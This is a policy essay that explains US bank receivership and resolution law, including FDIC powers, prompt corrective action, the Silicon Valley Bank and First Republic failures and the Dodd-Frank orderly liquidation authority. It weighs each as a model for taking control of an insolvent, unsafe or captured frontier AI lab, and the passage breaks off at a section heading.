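# Bank resolution and receivership as a model for taking control of a frontier AI lab

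## What would it mean to put an AI lab into receivership?

Receivership is the control of a failed company by an appointed receiver, who takes over the powers of its owners and managers to sell the company or wind it down. In the United States, the familiar case is a bank. On Friday, 10 March 2023, California's financial regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, as receiver. By Monday, customers had full access to their money at a temporary "bridge" bank, which the FDIC had set up to keep the business going until it found a buyer. About two weeks later, First-Citizens, a healthy bank, took over all the deposits and some $72 billion of the assets. Carpenter and Contino (2023) explain in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* that Congress created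 a special regime for failed banks in place of ordinary bankruptcy. Resolution is the general term for a public authority's handling of a failing institution under special law.

No US law provides for the resolution of a frontier AI lab, meaning a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If a lab collapsed or turned out to be dangerous, it would be useful to have a public body that could take control on a Friday and have the lab running under new management on Monday. Whether bank law is the right pattern depends on exactly what a receiver does, and people tend to make this unclear by using "takeover" for several different things.

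### Five ways to deal with a troubled company

Four questions tell these things apart: who controls the firm, for whose benefit, for how long, and what the owners keep.

| | Who controls the firm | For whose benefit | For how long | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Its own board and managers | Owners, within rules that protect the public | Indefinitely | Shares, votes and profits |
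| Ordinary bankruptcy | Often the existing managers, under a court | Mainly creditors | Until the court approves a plan or a trustee sells the assets | Whatever they can negotiate, often little |
| Conservatorship | A conservator | The firm and those who depend on it | Until the firm is healthy, or goes into receivership | Their shares, without control |
| Receivership | A receiver | For a bank, depositors and the insurance fund first | Until the receiver has sold everything and settled all claims | A claim on anything left at the end |
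| Nationalisation | The state, as owner | The public, as the government sees it | As long as the state likes | Payment for what they lost |

Corporate bankruptcy and bank receivership differ in who controls the process. Large companies that go bankrupt mostly file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which aims to reorganise the business and keep it running. Bliss and Kaufman (2006), in *A comparison of U.S. corporate and bank insolvency resolution*, point out that senior managers usually continue to run the firm, and that for the first 120 days only they may propose a reorganisation plan. Creditors have a legal right to take part, and a judge makes the final decision. In a bank receivership, the FDIC makes the final decision, and a court can review its actions only afterwards and on narrow grounds.

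When the FDIC becomes a bank's conservator or receiver, it takes over all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. A conservator has to make the bank sound and solvent again and carry on its business, while a receiver has to liquidate it. Bank conservatorships are very rare. Carpenter and Contino cite a count of two banks between 1934 and 2005.

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution then requires just compensation for the private property taken. In discussions of AI, the word often covers much more. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure of a company as the most extreme of many possible controls, and argues that the real questions concern custody, access, the authority to release a model and the right to make the final decision. That is a helpful correction, but it omits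 what is distinctive about a receiver, who holds the company on behalf of other people and must dispose of it. According to the FDIC's history of the 2008–2013 crisis, a receivership lasts until all the assets have gone and every claim has been dealt with, whereas nationalisation has no such end date.

### Why banks have a law of their own

Depositors can withdraw their money in full at any moment, while the bank has lent most of it out for years. This normally works because only a few depositors withdraw on any given day. But once a rumour starts, each depositor does best by withdrawing before the others, and even a bank with good loans can run out of cash. In *Insolvency*, a chapter in an International Monetary Fund volume, Hupkes (2022) adds that the trouble spreads to other banks, because people read one bank's failure as a sign about the next and because banks owe each other money through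 the payment system.

Courts are poorly suited to handling a failing bank, because news of a hearing can itself start a run, and financial assets, unlike a warehouse full of goods, can disappear secretly and very fast. So bank supervisors step in before insolvency and without a full hearing, and individual creditors get little say. Unlike a bankruptcy trustee, the receiver aims to limit damage to the banking system, even if that means getting a worse price for the assets. *A Functional Analysis of SIFI Insolvency*, a Texas Law Review article about systemically important financial institutions, contrasts bankruptcy, which starts from equal treatment of creditors, with insolvency law for these institutions, which exists to protect a favoured group (depositors, in the case of banks).

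How much of this carries over to an AI lab? The run doesn't, at least in the strict sense, since a lab's customers hold subscriptions and contracts, and can't all demand their money back on Tuesday. Contagion is more plausible. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, warned that opaque debt structures are financing the AI build-out and that a bust could destabilise the American economy. (Schiff, a US senator, was arguing against bailouts.)

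The argument that delay destroys value carries over best from banks to AI labs. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises a Guardian essay in which Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that a new frontier model may earn well for only a few months before a newer one displaces it. If they are right, a lab could lose most of its saleable value during a year of litigation.

### What there is to take hold of

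A lab's most important asset is its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres that labs use to train and run models, and labs often rent it from cloud companies. A lab also has staff, code, data, customers and a board.

A receiver would want custody of the lab's assets, meaning the power to hold them and decide who may use them, whether or not it owns them. It could restrict access to the model weights by changing the passwords, but a copy taken earlier would still work as well as the original. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the receiver could not detect a theft by checking what the lab still has, as a bank can by counting its money.

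A receiver would mostly inherit contracts to use other companies' computers, which would last only as long as somebody kept paying. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. The company rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Even "Anthropic Direct", its plan for data centres of its own, consists of leases under which partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini puts Anthropic's future commitments at $542–567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, which is about Forlini's figure plus the SpaceX deals and the leases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft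 would be awkward suppliers for a receiver to deal with because they are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors.

Code, training data and records are more like a bank's books, and a receiver could hold them in much the same way. Anthropic, for example, spent years building the software that spreads its work across several makes of chip, and without it the rented machines would be worth less to anyone who took over. The receiver would also take over customer contracts, though the customers could leave. Staff are the one part of the lab a receiver can't hold at all, though it can offer them money to stay.

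The board's powers would pass to the receiver by law, but it can be complicated to say who held them. Under the unusual arrangement described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Employees get another class of shares, with votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

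### From supervisor to custodian

In a resolution, the state goes from supervising assets in private hands to being responsible for them itself. Before a bank fails, supervisors read its books and can order it to raise capital or stop certain activities, but the bank owns its loans and its managers decide what happens to them. When the bank is closed, the receiver's first task is to take custody of the premises and of all the records, loans and other assets, according to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*. Ordinary supervision also ends at that point, whereas a bank in conservatorship still answers to its regulator.

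Moving from supervision to control would be a bigger jump for a lab than for a bank. A supervisor might test a model before release or inspect the security around the weights, but the lab would still run the model. A custodian would have to decide on the first morning whether the model keeps answering customers, which engineers keep their access, and whether a half-finished training run continues. Switching everything off would also be a decision, and customers would notice within minutes. A receiver who takes over a bank's mortgage book holds claims to money, whereas one who takes over frontier weights and the compute to run them holds the capability itself. An agency that is good at inspecting labs may not know what to do with that capability.

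### Three test cases

A lab could become insolvent if its revenue stalled while its compute bills continued. Anthropic is not in this position (Mowshowitz counts about $131 billion on hand), but some of its compute contracts run for as long as 20 years. An insolvent lab could file for Chapter 11, which has some appeal. Bankruptcy brings a stay, which stops creditors from collecting and keeps most contracts in force, and Bliss and Kaufman note that the FDIC has no general power of that kind. Some in Congress favor bankruptcy too. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports on a nonbinding measure from Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters that calls for failing AI companies to go into bankruptcy without a federal rescue. But bankruptcy law has no counterpart to bank law's concern for third parties, so it gives the court little reason to ask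 whether the highest bidder for the lab's weights should have them.

An unsafe lab pays its bills but poses a severe danger, perhaps because it cannot prevent thieves from stealing a model that would help them build a weapon. Creditors have no default on which to force a bankruptcy, and shareholders may be happy with the lab's performance. Regulators could give the lab orders if they had the authority. A takeover becomes relevant when the lab ignores those orders or cannot carry them out.

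A captured lab is one whose insiders have taken control outside its proper governance. For example, executives might stay after the board votes to dismiss them and lock everyone else out of the weights. The lab may be solvent, and its models may be harmless under anyone else's control. It is hard to say what counts as proper governance. If Anthropic's founders and employees lost a vote against the trust and kept the weights anyway, that would be capture. Outvoting the trust by the procedure in the company's charter would follow its governance as written, whatever one thought of the result.

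Congress wrote bank law for something close to the insolvent lab, and the danger it addresses is that people will lose money. Its most precise trigger, meaning a condition that has to hold before the authority may take control, is tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets. Regulators can also appoint a receiver for a bank that is in an "unsafe or unsound condition", conceals its books or wilfully violates a final cease-and-desist order. Carpenter and Contino mention a suggestion that the risk of insider abuse is a main reason for having a special regime. These grounds seem to cover the other two cases as well, but they sit beside grounds that concern practices likely to cause insolvency, or to seriously harm depositors or the insurance fund. The receiver's duties are also financial. It must normally choose the method that costs the insurance fund least, and then pay claims in a fixed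 order, with shareholders last.

An unsafe lab has no depositors or insurance fund, and it could be well capitalized. A receiver who followed the rules for banks would try to sell the lab's assets at a good price, which would pass the weights and their danger to a new owner. Conservatorship suits unsafe and captured labs better because its purpose is to repair a company and keep it running. But the conservator's statutory goal is a sound and solvent bank, which doesn't help with a lab that was already solvent. The FDIC also has very little experience as a conservator.

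Until 2026, most of this was discussed only in AI safety circles and scenario exercises. Then the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the government temporarily restricted access to one of them. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June, in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had both become more open to partial public ownership of AI companies. By the autumn, members of Congress were arguing over what should happen if one of those companies ran out of money.

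## How does the FDIC take over a failing bank?

The regulator that chartered a bank usually decides whether to close it. For a national bank, that is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and for a state bank, it is the state's banking department. The regulator then appoints the FDIC as receiver, a role the FDIC must accept for a federally chartered bank and may accept for a state one. The FDIC can also appoint itself, after consulting the regulators, if it finds legal grounds for a takeover and concludes that one is necessary to limit the insurance fund's losses. A regulator that is slow to act or too close to the bank therefore can't block a closure on its own.

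These rules come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and cover only insured banks and savings institutions. The orderly liquidation authority of 2010 covers other large financial companies. *Insurance Funds* (12 U.S.C. 1821), the section of the U.S. Code that contains the receivership powers, lists no amendment after December 2012, but the agencies changed how they apply the law in 2025 and 2026.

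### Grounds for a takeover

The Act lists thirteen grounds for appointing a conservator or receiver, and any one is enough. Six are about money, such as the bank's assets being worth less than its debts, or the bank being likely to run out of cash to pay its depositors. The other seven matter more for an AI lab because they can apply to a solvent bank.

The broadest ground for appointing a receiver is an "unsafe or unsound condition to transact business". The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, so the regulator has to use its judgment. Wilful violation of a final cease-and-desist order is a much narrower ground.

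Under the concealment ground, a regulator can take over a bank that hides its books, records or assets, or refuses to let an examiner inspect them. The regulator doesn't have to show that the hidden records contained anything bad, because an examiner who can't see the loan files can't tell whether the bank is solvent. The same reasoning would apply to an AI lab that refused to let inspectors test a model, and proving the refusal would be far easier than proving that the model was dangerous.

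A money laundering conviction is also a ground for taking over a bank, once the Attorney General notifies the regulator. Of the grounds for takeover, this is the closest to the case of an unsafe AI lab, because the harm falls mostly on outsiders and the bank may be very profitable. But a conviction can take years, which would be too slow if thieves might copy a model next week.

The remaining grounds are the loss of deposit insurance, violations or practices likely to weaken the bank or seriously harm its depositors, and consent. The board of a failing bank has a reason to consent because the Act shields directors who agree to a takeover in good faith from suits by shareholders and creditors.

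In August 2026 regulators narrowed the meaning of a closely related term, "unsafe or unsound practice". It had never had a binding regulatory definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The OCC and FDIC's rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), took effect on 2 November. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that a practice must now depart from accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either threaten material harm to the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, or have already done such damage. The Federal Reserve, which supervises some state banks, didn't join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance.

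The definition applies to enforcement under section 8 of the Act, whereas the grounds for receivership are in section 11 and refer to an unsafe *condition*. But the definition probably still has some effect on receivership, because the cease-and-desist orders that a bank might later violate are issued under section 8. Bank regulators are moving towards a more strictly financial idea of safety, which makes their wording a worse fit for a lab whose danger is unrelated to its balance sheet.

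### The 90-day clock

Most of the grounds allow a takeover without requiring one. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", rules that require regulators to take stronger action as a bank's capital shrinks. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets at book value and paid its debts.

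| Capital tier | What puts a bank there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalized | Capital at or above every required minimum | The bank may not make payouts to owners that would leave it undercapitalized |
| Undercapitalized | Capital below any one minimum | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Capital significantly below any one minimum | The regulator must step in, for example by ordering a share sale or the dismissal of executives |
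| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | A receiver, a conservator or a documented alternative within 90 days |

Tangible equity is a strict measure of capital. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a manual chapter, defines it as core ("tier 1") capital plus any perpetual preferred stock that core capital leaves out. A bank with $100 billion of assets reaches the 2 percent threshold when its tangible equity falls to $2 billion. On paper, it can still pay everyone. Regulators aim to close it while that is still true, because a failing bank's assets tend to sell for less than their book value.

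Once a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. The regulator can take a different action if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC concurs. That alternative expires after another 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again. Under the U.S. Code, the regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, a record of keeping to its capital plan, sustainable or improving earnings, and a falling share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that they don't expect the bank to fail.

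Dangerous conduct alone never starts the 90-day clock, which depends entirely on capital. If a regulator finds, after a hearing, that a bank is in an unsafe condition, it can treat the bank roughly as if it were one capital tier lower, but no lower than "significantly undercapitalized", which is still too high a tier to start the clock. The regulator therefore has discretion over how to respond to dangerous conduct.

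If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the bank's regulator must normally report on why supervision didn't prevent the loss.

A 2% equity threshold works because accountants have, over a long time, agreed on what equity is. No comparable number exists for how dangerous a lab is. A lab's cash could serve as the trigger for insolvency, but unsafe or captured labs would need a different trigger to keep a reluctant regulator from delaying.

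### What the receiver can do

The FDIC takes over the powers of the bank's owners and managers "by operation of law", so nobody has to sign anything and the shareholders don't vote. It can run the bank, merge it or transfer its assets and debts without the consent of the other parties to the bank's contracts, so a clause that forbids the bank from assigning a contract doesn't stop a sale. A sale to another existing bank does need the approval of a bank regulator.

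The receiver then decides which of the bank's contracts to keep. It can enforce these even if they contain a clause ending them on insolvency or the appointment of a receiver. For the first 90 days (45 in a conservatorship), the other party generally can't terminate a contract or seize the bank's property without the FDIC's consent. This partly makes up for the lack of a bankruptcy-style stay. The pause for swaps and similar financial contracts is much shorter, normally lasting until 5 p.m. on the business day after a receiver is appointed. Suppliers who keep working get their contractual rate, and their bills rank as administrative expenses, which the receiver pays before it pays depositors.

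The receiver can also repudiate a contract, which means refusing to perform it any longer. It must decide within a reasonable period that the contract is burdensome and that repudiating it would help wind up the bank's affairs in an orderly way. The other party can then claim its direct losses, but not lost profits or punitive damages. A landlord can claim unpaid rent up to the date of repudiation, but nothing for the remaining years of the lease. If a lab had committed to decades of data-centre rent, this would be one of the receiver's most valuable powers. Landlords would presumably anticipate the risk and charge the lab more for it.

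Several provisions target misconduct by insiders. A receiver can undo certain transfers of property that insiders made in the previous five years to cheat the bank or obstruct its regulators. It can also ask a court to freeze a person's assets without having to show, as an ordinary plaintiff must, that the harm would be immediate and irreparable. Directors and officers are personally liable for gross negligence, and those who took a material part in transactions that caused a substantial loss can't buy the bank's assets from the FDIC. These tools would be useful against people who had captured a lab if they took property that a court could order them to return, but a secret copy of the weights would be harder to recover.

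If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank. The OCC charters it as a new national bank (or a federal savings association), and the FDIC appoints between five and ten directors. The bridge bank needs no capital, because the FDIC can provide operating funds. The FDIC chooses which assets and debts to move to the bridge bank, and the rest stay in the receivership, usually along with the shareholders' claims. Bridge bank status lasts two years, and the FDIC can grant up to three one-year extensions. The bridge bank is legally not a federal agency, and its staff don't become federal employees simply by working there.

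### The cheapest option, with an exception

To apply the least-cost test, the FDIC compares all the possible ways of meeting its obligation to insured depositors and picks the one that costs the insurance fund the least. It compares them at present value, discounting future payments and receipts to what they are worth today, and keeps a record of its assumptions for at least five years.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of insured deposits, and paying those depositors and selling off the loans would cost the FDIC's insurance fund $2 billion. One buyer will take only the insured deposits if the FDIC contributes $1.5 billion, and another will take every deposit if it contributes $1.8 billion. The FDIC has to accept the first offer, even though the second would protect every depositor and still cost less than liquidation.

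Losses to uninsured depositors can do serious damage if those depositors are companies that need the money for Friday's payroll, or if depositors elsewhere panic. Federal law therefore has a systemic-risk exception to the least-cost rule. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would reduce that harm. The Secretary notifies two congressional committees within three days, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviews the decision afterwards. The FDIC recovers the extra loss through a special charge on the banking industry.

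The exception is the part of the process that comes closest to accounting for how a failure would affect everyone else. But it applies only after the FDIC has become receiver, and it only lets the agency spend more. A receiver for an AI lab would most need the power to reject a good price because the buyer is dangerous, and no equivalent exception gives the FDIC that power.

### What a court can do about it

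No court may "restrain or affect" the FDIC's exercise of its powers as conservator or receiver unless the FDIC asks it to or the Act provides otherwise. Judges have generally read this bar broadly. If someone was already suing the bank, the receiver can request a pause of up to 90 days, and the court must grant it. No other federal or state agency can direct the FDIC in either role.

A bank can seek court review after it is closed. If the FDIC appointed itself receiver, or if a federal regulator appointed it to a state bank under prompt corrective action, the bank has 30 days to ask a federal district court to remove the receiver. The court decides on the merits and either dismisses the case or orders the removal. A bank closed by its state's regulator must rely on state law instead, and a separate statute covers national banks. Even if a bank wins, the FDIC may have already sold the business.

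The receiver publishes a notice giving creditors at least 90 days to file claims, then has 180 days to decide on each one. A creditor whose claim is denied normally has 60 days to sue or ask for an administrative review. The FDIC's maximum liability to a creditor is what the creditor would have received in a straightforward liquidation, so a creditor can't demand a share of the extra value that a bridge bank preserved.

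### Silicon Valley Bank, day by day

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. More than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, and many belonged to technology start-ups whose founders and investors talked to each other. The bank had also bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value as rates rose. The rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital, so it officially counted as well capitalized, and the 90-day deadline for acting on a critically undercapitalized bank never applied.

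On Wednesday, 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion. On Friday they tried to withdraw another $100 billion, according to Senate testimony by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, reported in NBC Palm Springs' *Takeaways from the Senate hearing on recent bank failures* (2023). The two amounts together equaled about four-fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday, citing insolvency and inadequate liquidity.

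The first plan followed the ordinary rules. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a new bank, where customers would have access to them by Monday. Uninsured depositors would get a partial payment within a week and a certificate for the rest, which would pay out as the FDIC sold the failed bank's assets.

Late on Friday the FDIC also emailed the staff, offering them 45 days of employment at one and a half times their salary, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work* (2023). The bank had 8,528 employees at the end of 2022. An FDIC spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *SVB's New Owner, the FDIC, Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment* (2023) that asking people to stay is standard practice and one of the first things the agency does. The offer gave the FDIC time, but employees were free to decline it and had to weigh a few weeks of good pay against looking for another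 job immediately.

By Sunday the ordinary plan looked too risky. Regulators in New York closed Signature Bank, and the government invoked the systemic-risk exception for both banks so that every depositor would have full access to their money on Monday. The FDIC's chair, Martin Gruenberg, later argued that without this "there would have been a contagion", as Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023) reports. That is plausible, but it can't be tested.

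On Monday the FDIC transferred all the deposits and nearly all the assets to a bridge bank with a new chief executive. The bank's parent company wasn't part of the receivership and filed for ordinary bankruptcy that Friday. On Sunday, 26 March, First-Citizens bought $72 billion of the assets at a discount of $16.5 billion. About $90 billion of securities and other assets stayed with the FDIC.

The FDIC's estimate of the cost has changed over time. Gruenberg first put it at $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank and $2.5 billion for Signature, according to S&P Global. A later FDIC estimate, in a document republished by Compliance Alliance, was $16.1 billion and $2.4 billion. By March 2024 the estimated total for the two banks was back at $22.5 billion, of which the FDIC attributed $19.2 billion, or about 85%, to protecting uninsured depositors under the exception. Other banks are paying for that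 part of the loss. The final figure will be known only when the receiverships end, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

The emergency response was impressive. A bank larger than most companies changed hands twice in 17 days, and its customers lost access to their money only for a weekend. But the early triggers worked badly. The Federal Reserve had put the bank under a new team of supervisors in 2021, and its review found poor risk management and controls that hadn't kept pace with the bank's growth (Federal Reserve, 2023). Yet nobody removed the managers or closed the bank until depositors forced regulators to act, and an AI lab might not have depositors who could do the same.

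### First Republic and the biggest banks

The next large failure drew sharper criticism because the buyer was already the largest bank in the country. On 1 May 2023 California's regulator closed First Republic, which had about $229 billion of assets, and the FDIC immediately sold almost all of it to JPMorgan Chase. JPMorgan already held more than 10% of US deposits. The law normally stops a bank of that size from growing further by merger, but makes an exception for buying a failing bank. The FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $13 billion.

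Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the government had helped a bank already considered too big to fail become bigger. Only a very large bank can absorb another large bank over a weekend, so each big failure tends to make the surviving banks larger and their own failures harder to handle.

The usual reply is that the FDIC held an auction and had to take the least costly bid. Waiting for a smaller buyer would also have had drawbacks, because bridge banks tend to lose customers and staff while the FDIC looks for a buyer. *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), an FDIC speech to European officials, compares this problem to a melting ice cube. Both of the bridge banks set up in March 2023 lost deposits and value. The FDIC now considers a sale over the closing weekend generally the best outcome, and in April 2025 it stopped requiring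 large banks to build their resolution plans around a bridge bank.

This explains why the FDIC sold to JPMorgan, but the sale still increased concentration. The better solution is to have more bidders. The FDIC has said that its eligibility criteria for bidders are too restrictive for large failures, and it planned to start testing a process in January 2026 for approving non-bank bidders in advance. Private equity firms could then buy some of the assets or join a bank in bidding for the whole failed bank. A receiver selling a frontier lab would face a worse version of this problem, because the companies best able to start running the lab overnight would be its rivals and cloud suppliers.

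### What the FDIC has ready beforehand

A closing weekend goes quickly because most of the preparation is done beforehand. Examiners have been reading the bank's books for years, and when it fails, its regulator has to give the receiver all the supervisory records. Large banks file resolution plans that describe their operations, and the FDIC wants them to be able to open a "virtual data room", an online store of documents for bidders, at short notice. Bidders have told the FDIC that up-to-date liquidity data and internal risk reports would lead to better offers. The examiners may still have looked for the wrong thing. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, Senator John Kennedy complained that even the official stress tests hadn't covered rising interest rates, though the FDIC at least knew what kind of business it was taking over.

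The FDIC also has an insurance fund, which banks pay for through regular premiums. The fund lets the receiver protect insured depositors before it has sold anything. Even so, the 2023 failures left the FDIC so short of cash that it borrowed from the Federal Reserve at a penalty rate and took nearly nine months to repay the loans. It has since been working on faster ways to raise cash against a failed bank's assets. A lab's receiver would need cash from the first day to pay for compute and salaries, but AI companies have no comparable fund.

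There are thousands of other banks in the United States, and many of them know how to take over deposits and a loan book. They can also work out what to bid, because a mortgage has a borrower, an interest rate and a payment history, and many bonds have a market price. FDIC staff often needed days to compare bids under the least-cost test with the agency's old computer model, and a new model does it in hours. Frontier weights have no payment history, and they are harder to share in a data room. A bidder can read a bank's loan files without acquiring the loans, but a bidder who gets a copy of the weights to inspect already has most of what is for sale.

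## How does the Dodd-Frank power work, and could it reach an AI lab?

The FDIC's power over a failed bank doesn't extend to the bank's parent company. Silicon Valley Bank's parent went through ordinary bankruptcy. Before 2010, so did most large financial companies without insured deposits when they failed, unless the government rescued them. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act created an alternative, the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the government put a failing large financial company into FDIC receivership. This is the closest US law comes to a bank-style takeover of a company that isn't a bank. It doesn't cover AI labs, and widening the definition of who it covers would solve only part of the problem.

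### Lehman Brothers and AIG

On 15 September 2008, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers file for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law allowed Lehman's trading partners to cancel their derivatives contracts at once. A money market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its investors in full, so investors panicked and pulled their money out of other funds too. The next day the government tried a rescue instead. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments, and the bailout angered the public.

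The FDIC couldn't step in because neither company was an insured bank. *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2023), by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes this gap and cites estimates that the crisis cost the US economy more than $10 trillion. Congress wanted a third option, in which a receiver would keep the important parts of a company running while its owners and lenders took the losses.

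### The three keys

Three parties must agree to a takeover, under what the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) calls the "three keys" process. The Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board must each recommend it in writing, by a vote of at least two-thirds of their serving members. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President. If the company or its largest US subsidiary is a broker-dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office takes the FDIC's place, and because that office is part of the Treasury, Treasury officials hold two of the three keys. The protection this process gives also depends on whether the two boards can refuse the President.

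The written recommendation has to explain, among other things, why bankruptcy isn't appropriate and how a default would affect low-income, minority and underserved communities. The Secretary must then make seven findings, which come from the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*:

1. The company is in default or in danger of default.
2. Its failure, and its resolution under ordinary law, would seriously harm financial stability in the United States.
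3. No viable private-sector alternative would prevent the default.
4. The effect on creditors, shareholders and others in the market is appropriate, given what the takeover would do for financial stability.
5. The takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness elsewhere.
6. A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt (bonds that can turn into shares) that is subject to such an order.
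7. The company is a "financial company" as the law defines it.

A company is in default or in danger of default if it meets any one of four tests. The first is that it is in bankruptcy or likely to be there soon. The second is that it faces losses that will use up nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding them. The third is that it owes, or is likely to owe, more than its assets are worth. The fourth is that it is, or is likely to be, unable to pay its bills in the normal course of business.

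All four tests are about money. Bank law also allows a takeover when a bank hides its records or wilfully violates a final order, but Title II, though modelled on bank law, has no such grounds.

### Twenty-four hours in court

If the company's board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If the board refuses, the Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, DC. Under the U.S. Code, the petition is sealed, and the company gets notice and can object at a confidential hearing. Anyone who recklessly reveals that the case exists faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The secrecy is meant to prevent a run, which could cause the default in dispute.

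The judge can review only the first and last of the seven findings, those on default and on whether the company is a financial company, and can reject them only if they are "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, a court asks whether the official looked at the relevant evidence and reached a conclusion that the evidence can reasonably support. A judge who would have decided differently may therefore still have to approve. A company could argue that the Secretary had overlooked $20 billion of its assets, but not that bankruptcy would work well enough or that its failure wouldn't hurt anybody else.

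If the court doesn't rule within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically and the FDIC becomes receiver. If the court rules against the Secretary, it must immediately give its reasons, and the Secretary can amend and refile the petition. A company that loses has 30 days to appeal, but the appeal court considers the same two points by the same standard. No court can pause the takeover in the meantime, so the FDIC might sell much of the company before an appeal succeeds.

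Title II is more generous than bank receivership in one way, because a closed bank can go to court only afterwards. But a day is very little time to contest the valuation of a company that may have a trillion dollars of assets. Most of the scrutiny comes after the appointment. The Secretary must notify congressional leaders within 24 hours, the FDIC must report to Congress within 60 days, and the Comptroller General then reviews the decision.

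### What happens to the company

The old board loses its powers as soon as the FDIC becomes receiver. By law, the FDIC cannot keep managers who were responsible for the company's condition, and it can reclaim pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure. Regulators can also ban some of them from the financial industry for at least two years. The U.S. Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors* limits the ban to people who benefited from misconduct that contributed to the failure, and who were dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the company's safety.

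Most other staff would stay. A bridge company would take over the business, and the FDIC would choose its directors and executives from a list it keeps of vetted people who could serve at short notice. The new managers would make the everyday decisions. The FDIC would approve the restructuring plan, major sales and the use of public money, and could dismiss directors at will. Like a bridge bank, the bridge company can last five years at most, counting extensions. The receivership must end within three years, or five with both extensions, unless a lawsuit is still running.

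Shareholders are last in line for payment, just behind former senior executives and directors with claims for unpaid salary. Other employees' claims for unpaid salary rank much higher, up to a cap.

The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the bridge company going. At first it can borrow up to 10% of the failed company's total assets, which would be $100 billion for a company with $1 trillion. To borrow more, or for longer than 30 days, it needs a Treasury-approved repayment plan, and the limit becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The receiver pays its own expenses first, then the Treasury, then other creditors. The law doesn't allow taxpayers to bear any loss, so if the assets aren't enough to repay the Treasury, the FDIC has to charge large financial companies for the rest, mainly those with at least $50 billion of assets.

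The law also requires that every company in a Title II receivership "shall be liquidated". The old legal company has to end, but its business can carry on under new owners. The FDIC can't repair the company and hand it back to its old owners, as a conservator could. The FDIC doubts that it could find a buyer for a whole megabank, or sell a controlling stake on the stock market, in a reasonable time. It therefore plans to give creditors shares and bonds in a successor company, a process it expects to take at least nine months.

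### Taking over only the parent

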